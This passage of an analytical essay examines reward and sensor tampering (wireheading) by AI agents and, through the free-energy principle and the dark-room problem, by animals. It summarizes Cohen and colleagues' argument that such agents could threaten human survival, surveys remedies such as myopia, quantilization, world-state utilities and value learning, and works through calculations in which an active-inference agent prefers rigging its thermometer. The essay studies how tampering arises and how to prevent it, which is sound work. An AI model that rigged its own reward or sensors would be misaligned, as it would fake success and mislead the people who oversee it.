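The fifth assumption is false for most of today's machines in most of their jobs. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* concedes that it fails for a system restricted to simple actions, but points out that internet access would make many complex actions available. The third assumption is harder to assess. A preference for simpler hypotheses would give the agent little reason to favour the box, since both hypotheses about its reward have to include the camera. But nobody has shown that every learning method would treat the two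 hypotheses equally, and the argument would fail for a method that strongly favoured the box.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, a successful card would earn 1, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10 percent chance. Each remaining step then adds 0.05 to the expected gain from testing. If testing means giving up one step's honest reward, it raises the expected total reward when more than ten steps remain. An agent that plans a million steps ahead would test even if it thought the camera hypothesis very unlikely.

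Cohen and colleagues discuss five possible ways to avoid this problem, though they have concerns about all of them. One is *myopia*, which means planning only a short way ahead. Another is risk aversion, which would make an agent wary of a test that might go badly. An agent could also imitate a person, infer its goal from human behaviour, or use *quantilization*, which means picking at random from the better options in a set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one.

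They also conclude that an agent of this kind would threaten human survival. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives each assumption a probability and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe exceeds 35 percent. An agent could tamper with its signal without causing a catastrophe, for instance if the signal were easy to secure and nobody tried to take it back.

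### Valuing the world instead of the input

The usual remedy is to give the agent a utility function *u* over states of the world. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the value of an action becomes

$$V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

This objective no longer includes the reward. A chess program with this objective gains nothing by altering its sensor, because the position on the board stays the same. Everitt and Hutter compare the program to someone who turns down the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions but cuts off contact with the real world, whereas a reward maximizer would accept it.

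Hibbard arrives at the remedy by considering his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness. He evaluates his model of the dogs rather than what he currently sees, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

Hibbard illustrates this with a small example of three switches, each on or off. The agent sees two of them and earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The switches follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them flips. The agent can also overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it can always work out the third switch from the previous step. If it overwrites its view, the random flips accumulate unseen. Under this rule, its guesses would be right only about 72 percent of the time after 70 steps and would eventually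 be no better than chance, so the agent does best by leaving its view alone.

Hibbard presents this as an example and doesn't claim to prove it for a broad class of agents. The motive to keep watching also depends on the randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent that had already learned the rule could guess correctly without observing. Designers would also have to describe what they want in terms that match something in the model the agent eventually learns, and the match could fail.

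In his 2013 note, Hibbard adds that the remedy requires an accurate model. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading, but an inaccurate model can also lead to something very like wireheading. Suppose an agent wants the room to be at 20 degrees and has noticed that the thermometer reads 20 whenever it cups the bulb. If its model omits the effect of a warm hand on the bulb, it may conclude that cupping the bulb heats the room, and would then tamper with its thermometer while trying to warm the room.

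*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* develops Hibbard's idea by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This shifts some of the incentive to tamper onto the model that produces those beliefs. An agent that expects to choose with a different model later may have an incentive to keep its present one, even when the change would be an improvement. This incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will use its present model for every later choice.

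Daniel Dewey's proposal of 2011, *value learning*, is often mentioned alongside Hibbard's but works differently. His agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one and learns about it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it weighs each possible future by how likely it is and by the utility functions that the agent would then find credible:

$$V(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

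Strictly, the utility functions *U* score histories *h* of actions and observations rather than states of the world. But a history includes the agent's own actions, so a suitable *U* can score a history with a faked reading lower than one with a genuine reading.

However, the same history also determines which *U* the agent will believe in. Everitt and Hutter point out that some value learners may want to alter their input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy. For each action, their own agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward a truthful sensor would report, given the agent's uncertainty about what is valuable. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. For example, a chess program with no idea which positions are winning should think rewards of 1 and −1 equally likely. If an action makes a reward of 1 certain,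 the predictions disagree and the program may not take it.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the agent's choices depend only on the states it expects and its current beliefs about their value. How to specify those beliefs robustly remains an open question. The test detects evidence that has become more predictable than the agent's uncertainty justifies. That extra predictability is what would make tampering attractive to a surprise minimizer, so applying the test to one would mean overriding its objective.

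### Does a trained agent want reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that many of these arguments wrongly treat reward as what an agent wants rather than as a signal that trains it. *Two notions of a goal* discusses his claim that reward is not the optimization target.

In common forms of reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to act that way in similar situations. The agent doesn't need to think about reward. Suppose engineers train a controller by rewarding it whenever it heats a cold room. Training strengthens whatever in the controller recognizes cold rooms and starts the boiler. If the controller has never touched the thermometer, training has not strengthened any tendency to touch it, even though touching it would have earned as much reward.

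A controller that had come to value warm rooms might have a reason to avoid its reward button. If it understood its own training, it could foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave the room cold. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care about many other things.

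The objection doesn't apply to agents that calculate the expected reward of each action and choose the action with the highest. Choosing this way makes them aim at reward, as Turner accepts for AIXI. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar planner, so their conclusion depends on the claim that advanced systems will plan this way.

A second reply is that certain learning algorithms provably find the strategy with the highest reward, so they will find tampering if it earns the most. But the proofs require the agent to try every option repeatedly, and Turner answers that no agent in the real world explores like that, because some options would destroy it.

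*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Once its training ends, an agent pursues only the states it has learned to pursue, which may not match that measure. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, pursues such states while the measure continues to shape what it pursues. A controller that stumbled on the warm bulb after deployment could still pick up the habit if it kept receiving rewards.

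Language models raise a further difficulty, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner did not consider this in 2022 and has since become less sceptical that trained systems could come to seek reward. His objection shows that wireheading doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, so experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems do it.

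### Replacing reward with low surprisal

Everitt and his three colleagues leave *intrinsic* objectives, which an agent generates for itself, to future work. Surprisal is one of these. To see what it changes, replace the reward in the first formula with the logarithm of the probability that the agent's expectations *p* give to an input *x*:

$$V_{\text{surprise}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{x}B(x\mid s)\,\ln p(x)$$

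*B* is still what the agent predicts will happen if it acts, and *p* is the standard it uses to score the input. In the cold room, *B* might predict a reading of 17 if the agent does nothing, while *p* is still centred on 20.

If *p* never changes, ln *p* is a reward function over inputs that is highest at 20 degrees, so every step of the general argument still applies. The case for tampering needs fewer assumptions here than in the argument made by Cohen and colleagues. Their agent has to work out whether its reward stands for the box or for the camera image, so it matters whether the agent is biased and whether it would lose much by testing. A surprise minimizer with fixed expectations about its input doesn't face this question, because its objective is defined over the input. It still needs enough understanding to plan the tampering and enough power to carry it out. The ambiguity would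 return if the expectations were about the room itself, and active inference allows a designer to specify preferences that way.

Turner's objection also applies to surprise minimization. An agent that calculates the expected surprisal of each action and picks the action with the lowest is aiming at low surprisal, but an animal with good evolved habits may keep its surprisal low without calculating it or caring about it. According to the free-energy principle, lasting systems only behave *as if* they were minimizing surprisal. That is true of both the agent and the animal, so we can't infer from the principle alone that an animal would rig its senses if it could.

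The larger difference appears when *p* can change. Designers fix the maximum of a reward signal, so a reward maximizer that earns 0.5 can't turn it into 1 by getting used to it. It would have to rewrite its reward function, which is tampering. A surprise minimizer that gets used to 17 degrees also changes the standard by which it scores its input, but it does so through ordinary learning, which lowers surprisal just as much as cupping the bulb would have. An agent that can adjust its expectations therefore loses one motive for tampering, because learning can close the gap between what it expects and what it gets.

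It still has the prediction seeker's motive to tamper, though, because no amount of learning makes an untampered sensor perfectly steady. Suppose the readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Even if the agent has learned this exactly, its average surprisal is 1.42 nats. If it rigs the thermometer so that the standard deviation is only 0.01 degrees, and narrows its expectations to match, its average surprisal falls to −3.19 nats. (Surprisal can be negative here because it is calculated from a probability density.) Steadier readings would lower it further, with no limit in principle. If the thermometer displays only whole degrees, average surprisal can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the display is stuck and the agent has learned to expect that reading.

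How much the agent expects to gain from tampering depends on which expectations it uses to score future readings. Scoring them by present expectations is the counterpart of Schmidhuber's remedy for reward function tampering. Suppose the room is now at 20 degrees on average, the readings still vary by 1 degree, and the agent expects exactly that. Fixing the thermometer at 20 would lower the agent's average surprisal from 1.42 to 0.92 nats, a gain of half a nat per reading. If the agent scores future readings by the narrower expectations it will have by then, the gain is 4.61 nats. Using present expectations removes most of the incentive to tamper, but the remaining half nat is still enough to make the agent tamper if nothing else counts against it.

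## The dark-room problem and the charge that the brain manipulates its evidence

If steadier input means lower surprisal, an animal that minimizes surprisal should look for the steadiest input. A dark, silent room would be close to ideal, yet animals explore and play, and people get bored. Critics of the free-energy principle call this the *dark-room problem*. The replies depend on what an animal's expectations are about, and so does whether the animal would tamper with its own sensory evidence.

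### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton, Friston and Clark wrote *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, imagines turning up for a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. If he decides that he is at an athletics meeting, he is no longer surprised. But surprise is always relative to some interpretation of the world, so Thornton thinks it is circular to say that animals acquire their interpretations by reducing surprise.

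Theorists could avoid the circle by dropping interpretations and counting how often each raw sensation occurs. Thornton argues that this makes matters worse, because an agent of this kind should move to the least stimulating place it can find and stay there, or block out its sensory data altogether.

He treats a dark room and a blindfold worn in daylight as equally absurd, though only the blindfold would be a crude form of sensory tampering. If only the variety of raw sensations matters, the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other.

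Thornton therefore sees a dilemma. If theorists can give an agent any interpretation they like, the dark room stops being a problem, but the claim that agents reduce surprise becomes true by definition. If they give the agent no interpretation, the claim has content but implies that animals behave very stupidly.

### Surprise relative to a model

Friston, the physicist, replies that the problem runs together two quantities. One is the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), which measures how varied they are. The other, H(s|m), is their average surprisal under the agent's model *m*. If sensation *s* occurs with frequency *P(s)* and the model gives it probability *p(s|m)*, they can be written as

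$$H(s)=-\sum_s P(s)\ln P(s)\qquad\qquad H(s\mid m)=-\sum_s P(s)\ln p(s\mid m)$$

A dark room minimizes the variety of an animal's sensory input, whereas the free-energy principle is about surprisal, which measures how improbable the input is under the animal's model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50 percent to seeing meadow, 30 percent to woodland, 19 percent to a stream and 1 percent to darkness. In its ordinary habitat, where the animal sees these scenes about as often as it expects, its average surprisal is 1.07 nats. In a dark room the input never varies, but every moment of darkness has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, so the animal should leave.

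Friston adds that dark-room agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves and find darkness unsurprising. He accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists.

He also compares an agent in a dark room to a football fan who is surprised to find the ground empty until he works out that he has come a day early. This comparison is a problem for Friston's reply, because the fan stops being surprised without going anywhere. An animal that could likewise conclude that it now lives in the dark would have no reason to leave. The reply works only if the animal has some expectations that it can't revise, or that change only over generations.

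Expectations about the body are the obvious candidates. The LessWrong post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes Friston as granting that closing one's eyes or heading for a dark room does avoid surprise, and calling it a nice description of going to bed. It can't last, because dehydration or low blood sugar eventually produces surprising states. Closing the eyes leaves the senses inside the body working, so thirst still reveals the body's condition, just as the second thermometer revealed that the room was still cold when the agent had warmed only one bulb.

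Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, mostly agrees with Friston but worries that the account is too flexible, because it fits a species that lies still in a dark place full of nutrients as well as one that roams. In *The Problems with Prediction* (2017), Sims separates three dark-room objections. The first is that minimizing surprise means minimizing stimulation, and Friston's distinction answers it. The second is that surprise minimization can't account for play and exploration, and the third is that a theory flexible enough to account for them would be trivial.

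### Hunger, optimism and curiosity

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone criticize *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain's main job is to minimize the error in its predictions. They argue that an agent can "hack" this goal by going somewhere highly predictable.

They don't think hunger solves the problem. Borrowing a point from the philosopher Colin Klein, they note that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets worse until the person dies. Hunger that an agent fully expects gives it no reason to eat. For hunger to drive the agent out, the agent must keep expecting to be well fed even as evidence mounts that it isn't. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that existing solutions within predictive coding either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. He thinks the free-energy principle might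 avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world.

Sun and Firestone then ask why a thirsty agent should drink when it could remove the same error by expecting to stay thirsty, which may well be easier. Theorists could answer that some predictions cannot be revised. But people on a religious fast or a hunger strike seem to revise their predictions about what they will do when hungry or thirsty. And if people leave dark rooms because they predict they will, a similar prediction could explain anything anyone does. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, to which Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" used so loosely explains nothing.

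Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that an agent's predictions are biased towards favourable outcomes. The body still expects adequate blood sugar during a famine, so the animal keeps looking for food. Precision determines whether the agent acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. A child who thinks she is very good at maths but keeps getting poor results will eventually lower her expectations, and an expectation that had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

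This gives a reason to act instead of revising, but doesn't determine which action to take. An agent with a very precise expectation that its thermometer will read 20 degrees could meet it by heating the room or by cupping the bulb. One of their own examples shows that an optimistic prediction can come true through a change in the signal rather than in the outside world. When people confidently expect a placebo to relieve pain, the expectation alters how the pain signal is processed, even in the spinal cord, and leaves the cause of the pain alone. This isn't chosen tampering, because nobody selects the change from a set of options.

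Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue instead that an agent that minimizes surprise over a long period will accept some surprise now to learn things that prevent more later. Such an agent leaves the dark room out of curiosity, because gaining information lowers the expected free energy that it minimizes.

Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified the period over which agents are supposed to minimize surprise, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also point to people who replay a favourite song they know by heart and to a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, neither of whom has much to gain in future predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses rather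 than a testable hypothesis itself. If so, the principle alone can't rule out tampering, and any prediction about tampering has to come from a specific model built within the framework.

### A room that supplies what the agent expects

In a second article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and equipment for the body's other needs. An agent that expects only to stay in good bodily condition should be happy there for life, but they doubt that a person would stay. They allow that people may also expect to see particular friends and go on particular hikes, and would leave the room to do so.

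The drip in the Homeostatic Room really does feed the person attached to it, so the room deceives no one. But suppose the room also contains a device that supplies the sights, sounds and bodily sensations of the expected friends and hikes. The agent now receives inside the room whatever input it expected outside, so Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s|m) no longer gives it a reason to leave. Sun and Firestone come close to this argument but consider only a room that meets real needs. The device would let an animal fake the signs of success, as the delusion box did for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

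If the device copied the outside world perfectly, its input would be just as surprising as input from the real world. But the device can also produce less surprising input, as the example of the animal with four scenes shows.

| What the animal receives | Entropy of the input (nats) | Average surprisal under its model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant darkness | 0 | 4.61 |
| Its real habitat | 1.07 | 1.07 |
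| A recording with the same mix of scenes | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| A fixed picture of a meadow | 0 | 0.69 |

The picture produces less surprise than the animal's real habitat because it always shows a meadow, the most probable scene, while the habitat also contains less probable ones. So an agent that expects a rich world, but scores each scene separately, does best in a world that always shows the scene it considers most probable.

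Friston responds to the example of the fixed picture by saying that the models of animals in a changing world must include wandering from one sensory state to another. An animal that expects woodland to follow meadow would be surprised by an endless meadow. The device would then have to play a film instead of showing a picture, but it could still choose the most probable film and leave out the accidents, bad weather and hunger of real life.

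An agent might also expect never to climb into such a device. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to the sensations of climbing in, they have a surprisal of 13.8 nats, but it experiences them only once. The fixed picture reduces surprisal by 0.38 nats per scene, so after 37 scenes the total reduction exceeds the surprisal of climbing in.

A picture of a meadow would not satisfy an agent that expects to be in a real one and knows that it is looking at a picture. Friston's reply doesn't cover such expectations, because he defines average surprise over sensations. Theorists could add an expectation of living in the real world that the agent cannot revise, but Sun and Firestone would then have grounds to repeat their complaint, unless independent evidence showed that animals have this expectation.

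The agent also has a body that needs food. If the device comes with the feeding drip, the agent can live in it indefinitely. If the device instead fakes the feeling of being full, the agent starves, perhaps without much surprisal until shortly before it dies. Whether the agent would avoid this depends on how far ahead it looks, whether it foresees its death, and how its model scores death.

Friston's answer to the dark room therefore doesn't, on its own, answer the tampering problem, but the argument doesn't show that any animal would choose the device. Sun and Firestone doubt that people would stay in the Homeostatic Room, but this is an intuition, and nobody in the exchange reports an experiment on it. Even if people did leave, the reason could be that they have expectations about the world itself, or that they aren't surprise minimizers at all.

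### The crooked scientist

Hohwy and others compare the brain to a scientist who tests hypotheses against the evidence of the senses. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that the free-energy principle doesn't support this comparison. On their account, a brain that follows the principle is committed in advance to one theory, "I am alive". It gives rival theories no fair chance and manipulates the experiment until it gets the outcome it chose beforehand. They conclude that if such a brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist", though the only sort that could survive.

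Baltieri and Buckley (2019) study a simulated agent in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They likewise trace the dark-room paradox to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world.

The charge covers several kinds of misconduct. Suppose a botanist announces that her seedlings will be alive in a month. She could water them, which would make her hypothesis true. She could photograph only the healthy ones, which would bias her sample. Or she could let them all die and submit an old photograph, which would be faking the data and is the only one of the three that resembles sensory tampering.

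In the cases that Bruineberg and colleagues describe, people act to change their actual situation. A person with a temperature of 39.8 degrees goes to the doctor, and someone who is too hot takes a cold shower. A person sinking in the sea with a weight tied to their feet cuts the rope. Someone falling downstairs tries to regain their balance, even though their sensations make a fall the most likely outcome. Their remarks about rival theories and biased interpretation concern the selective use of real evidence. None of their examples involves a false signal, so their argument supports the charge that the brain is biased but not the charge that it falsifies its evidence.

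Their account even seems to rule out tampering. They introduce *embodied surprisal*, which measures how improbable an animal's condition is given what its kind of body needs to survive. A person with a fever who came to expect 39.8 degrees would not live long, because changing an expectation doesn't change embodied surprisal. Faking the signal wouldn't help either. Suppose healthy temperatures centre on 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. A temperature of 39.8 then has a surprisal 15.7 nats higher than 37 does. If the person chilled their temperature sensors until they registered 37, the surprisal of the signal would fall by 15.7 nats, but the embodied surprisal wouldn't change.

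However, Bruineberg and colleagues also say that an animal can't evaluate its embodied surprisal, because it doesn't know the conditions its body needs. It can work only with free energy, which they hold is never lower than embodied surprisal, so keeping free energy low also keeps embodied surprisal low. If the sensors are chilled, free energy is still never lower than the surprisal of the signal, but the signal no longer tracks the body. Low free energy therefore guarantees low embodied surprisal only while the senses are accurate, so this guarantee can't explain why an animal keeps them accurate.

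Natural selection is a better reason. An animal that made itself feel fed instead of eating would leave few descendants, so evolved animals probably have little ability or inclination to fake relief from hunger and thirst. This protection is weaker for signals that matter less to survival, and weaker still for devices that a species has never encountered. The wireheaded rats had the same evolutionary history as other rats, and it did not protect them.

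### What action does to a deceiver

Hohwy defends the view of the brain as an inferring machine and accepts that it leads to scepticism. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) places the agent behind a *Markov blanket*, a boundary made up of the sensory states through which the world affects the agent and the active states through which the agent affects the world. Anyone who knew the state of this boundary could predict the agent's internal states without knowing anything about the world beyond it. So if an evil demon produced exactly the sensory states that real trees and trains would produce, the agent could not tell the difference.

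Acting on the world can help an observer identify the causes of sensory evidence, but it can't rule out a deceiving demon. Hohwy uses an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer inside a cube with translucent walls sees five moving shadows on one wall and five on another. The shadows might come from ten birds, or from five birds and some mirrors. If the observer scared the birds on one side and both sets of shadows scattered, that would be evidence of a common cause, but the cause could still be a demon.

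Hohwy adds that action limits what the demon can do. When an agent predicts that its arm is going up, the demon must supply the sensations of a rising arm. Otherwise, the agent's prediction errors grow. The agent will revise its model at first, but if the errors continue, it will eventually cease to exist. A demon that wants to keep its victim alive therefore has to supply the sensations its victim predicts. Hohwy compares the two to pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which end up swinging in time. The agent must therefore be right about some of the world's causal structure, such as what tends to happen when it tries to raise its arm, though it may still know nothing about the demon.

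This result applies to deception by someone else. Hohwy explicitly sets aside the case in which the agent's actions directly cause its own sensory input, as they do in the delusion box. The agent fully controls the box's output but learns nothing from it about the world outside. An agent that cups a thermometer bulb learns slightly more, because its action changes the reading through a small part of the world. It learns correctly that cupping the bulb raises the reading, but nothing about the room.

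Hohwy also says that, under the free-energy principle, the agent needn't care whether it lives in the demon's world as long as its prediction error stays low. Such an agent would be indifferent between the real world and an equally predictable fake, and would prefer the fake only if it were more predictable, as the picture of the meadow is.

Hohwy's book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (MIT Press, 2026) takes up the worry that self-evidencing is circular and so can't lead to accurate beliefs. In the introduction, he says that self-evidencing promotes accurate representation, and that this is compatible with its self-serving side. He holds that such agents are neither always right nor always wrong. He now makes precision control the basic mechanism, and this control is based on the uncertainty the agent expects.

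Accuracy and self-interest usually go together when an agent can get predictable input only by keeping track of the world. If a device made predictable input easy to produce, the agent could serve its own interest without being accurate, and the compatibility of the two in ordinary life does not show what it would do then. Observation could not settle the question at the level of Hohwy's principle, which he presents as a priori. In his account, evidence bears on the *process theories* that describe how particular brains, animals or machines work, and these theories would have to specify how an agent compares a rigged sensor with an accurate one.

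## Whether active inference prefers a rigged sensor: a worked calculation

Active inference specifies how an agent compares a rigged sensor with an accurate one. The agent scores each *policy*, or course of action, by its expected free energy and favours the policy with the lowest score. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker and knowledge seeker each pursued a single aim, but expected free energy combines preferences with uncertainty, so whether the agent tampers depends on the values of both.

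### Two forms of the score

Suppose an agent is considering an action *a*. It predicts the hidden state *s* that will follow and the input *o* that it will receive. Its *prior preferences* P\* are the probabilities that encode which outcomes it expects and so seeks. If they cover inputs, one form of expected free energy is

$$G(a)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\left[Q(o\mid a)\,\|\,P^*(o)\right]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid a)}\left[H[P(o\mid s)]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

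*Risk* measures how far the predicted inputs are from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* measures how unpredictable the input would remain if the agent knew the state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the preference for low ambiguity with a person who loses their keys at night and searches first under a streetlight, because looking there will settle whether the keys are there.

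The other form is

$$G(a)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\left[\ln P^*(o)\right]}_{\text{distance from preferred outcomes}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\left[D_{KL}\left[Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\right]\right]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The first term is the average surprisal of the input under the agent's preferences. The second is the quantity the repaired knowledge seeker maximized, applied here to the hidden state. The second term is subtracted, so a policy scores better if the agent expects to learn more from it.

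The two forms agree. Risk is the average surprisal of the input minus the input's entropy, so risk plus ambiguity is the average surprisal minus the difference between entropy and ambiguity. That difference is the information gain, by the same identity that separated information from noise for the knowledge seeker.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) proves the agreement for models in which the action affects the input only through the state. A rigged sensor fits such a model if the state includes whether the sensor is rigged as well as the room's temperature.

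### A noisy sensor and a stuck one

The following calculation is an illustration built for the purpose, with invented numbers. An agent in a cold room can do one of two things:

- **Heating** makes the room warm with probability 0.9. The sensor stays as it is, and reads correctly 90 percent of the time.
- **Rigging** leaves the room warm with probability only 0.2, but makes the sensor always read "warm".

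The agent's model includes all of this. Its preferred distribution over readings gives "warm" a probability of 0.95 and "cold" a probability of 0.05. For now, the agent has no preferences about the room itself.

If it heats, the sensor can read "warm" because the room is warm and the sensor is right, or because the room is cold and the sensor is wrong. The probability of "warm" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for "cold". The two terms are

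$$\text{risk}=0.82\ln\frac{0.82}{0.95}+0.18\ln\frac{0.18}{0.05}=-0.121+0.231=0.110$$

$$\text{ambiguity}=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.095+0.230=0.325$$

so heating scores 0.435 nats. If the agent rigs the sensor, "warm" is certain. Risk is ln(1/0.95) = 0.051, and ambiguity is zero because the reading never varies. Rigging scores 0.051 and wins.

The second form gives the same totals. Heating has an average surprisal of −0.82 ln 0.95 − 0.18 ln 0.05 = 0.581. The readings have an entropy of 0.471, of which 0.325 is sensor noise, so the information gain is 0.146. Subtracting the gain from the surprisal gives a score of 0.435 again. The agent starts 90 percent confident that heating will work. A "warm" reading would raise that to 98.8 percent, and a "cold" reading would lower it to 50 percent. Rigging has an average surprisal of 0.051 and no information gain, so its score is 0.051.

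Most of the difference comes from ambiguity. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes minimizing ambiguity as choosing states that produce "unambiguous and informative outcomes", such as switching on a light in the dark. A stuck sensor gives the same reading in every state, so its outcomes are unambiguous but carry no information. Jamming a noisy sensor therefore lowers ambiguity as effectively as repairing it would, because both remove the noise that the ambiguity term penalizes.

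The rigging score doesn't depend on the chance that the room is warm after rigging, so it would be 0.051 even if rigging guaranteed a freezing room.

Active inference models usually convert scores into probabilities before choosing a policy. Under the standard rule, a policy's probability is proportional to *e*<sup>−*G*</sup>, so rigging has a probability of 59 percent here. An agent that always chooses the most probable policy would rig the sensor every time, while one that samples from these probabilities would heat the room about 41 percent of the time.

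### When information gain protects the sensor

Now suppose the honest sensor is perfect. The probability of a "warm" reading after heating is 0.9, the same as the probability of a warm room, and ambiguity is zero. Heating scores

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.95}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}=-0.04866+0.06931\approx 0.021$$

Rigging still scores 0.051, so the agent heats the room.

The second form explains the change. With a perfect sensor, the agent learns for certain whether the heating worked, which gives it 0.325 nats of information. Heating has an average surprisal of 0.346 nats, 0.294 more than rigging, so the information more than makes up for the less preferred readings. With the noisy sensor, heating has 0.530 nats more surprisal than rigging and gives only 0.146 nats of information.

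The agent that heats the room therefore accepts more expected surprisal than it has to. An agent that minimized only the surprisal of its readings would rig the sensor in both cases. The active inference agent does not rig it in the second case because its score also rewards learning.

This protection is fragile, though. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent prefers heating only if the honest sensor is right more than about 99.6 percent of the time. A stronger preference for "warm" can also make the agent prefer rigging, even when the honest sensor is perfect. If the agent prefers "warm" with probability 0.99, heating scores 0.144 and rigging scores 0.010, and the lower score is preferred. The two scores are equal at a preference of about 0.963.

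The result also depends on the heating being unreliable. If the heater always worked, there would be nothing to learn, and its score would rise to 0.051, the same as rigging. This is the same tie as the one between the room and the thermometer bulb.

### Preferences about the room

Designers can instead set the agent's preferences over states. The agent then compares the room it predicts with the room it prefers:

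$$G(a)=D_{KL}\left[Q(s\mid a)\,\|\,P^*(s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid a)}\left[H[P(o\mid s)]\right]$$

Suppose it prefers a warm room with probability 0.95 and has the original noisy sensor. Heating has a risk of 0.021, by the same sum as for the perfect sensor, and an ambiguity of 0.325, so it scores 0.346. Rigging has no ambiguity but a much greater risk:

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.95}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.05}=-0.312+2.218=1.906$$

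The agent strongly prefers heating to rigging the sensor. This setup is the active inference version of Hibbard's remedy for wireheading, which bases utility on a model of the world instead of on observations.

This case is hard to compare with the first because the two use different preferences. Champion and colleagues show that some preferences over inputs are incompatible with the model of the sensor. To prefer "warm" readings with probability 0.95 through a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, the agent would have to prefer a warm room with probability 1.06, which is impossible. Conversely, a preference of 0.95 for a warm room implies a preference of only 0.86 for "warm" readings. Using 0.86 in the first calculation gives heating a score of 0.331 and rigging 0.151. Rigging still wins because its score is lower, so the mismatch doesn't explain why the agent tampered.

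Da Costa and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that modellers can replace risk over states with risk over inputs by assuming that a certain divergence is small. This is the average difference between what the agent would believe about the state after an input and what its preferences imply it should believe. For heating with the noisy sensor, the divergence is only 0.014 nats, so the approximation works well. For rigging, it is 1.906 nats, which is the whole of the risk over states, so the approximation fails. The divergence is this large because a "warm" reading from a stuck sensor doesn't change the agent's prediction that the room is cold.

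An agent with preferences over states leaves the sensor alone here only because it knows what rigging does. If it mistook rigging for a perfectly reliable way of heating, like the agent that thought cupping the bulb warmed the room, it would prefer rigging, scoring it at 0.051 and ordinary heating at 0.346.

### A later signal that cannot be faked

An agent with preferences over inputs might still heat the room if it expected the cold to show up in another input. We can add a second, later signal to the first case, which has the noisy sensor. This signal is always "cold" or "warm" to match the room, and the agent can't rig it. The agent has the same preferences for this signal, and the room stays as the first action left it.

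Active inference agents commonly add up the expected free energy of each future step. The second signal has no ambiguity, so it adds only risk:

| Policy | First reading | Later signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.435 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Rigging | 0.051 | 1.906 | 1.958 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) The agent prefers heating because the rigged reading lowers its total by 0.384 nats now, but the cold room will probably add 1.886 nats later. The agent's preferences still concern only its inputs, but one of those inputs now depends on the room's temperature.

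Adding the steps separately counts some of heating's information twice, because the second reading repeats part of the first. Scoring both readings together raises heating's total to 0.602 and leaves rigging's unchanged, so the ranking stays the same.

The agent would also go back to rigging if it gave the second step less than about a fifth of the weight of the first. It would rig both signals if it could, for a total of 0.103, just as the agent with two thermometers could warm both bulbs.

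### An agent that can do both

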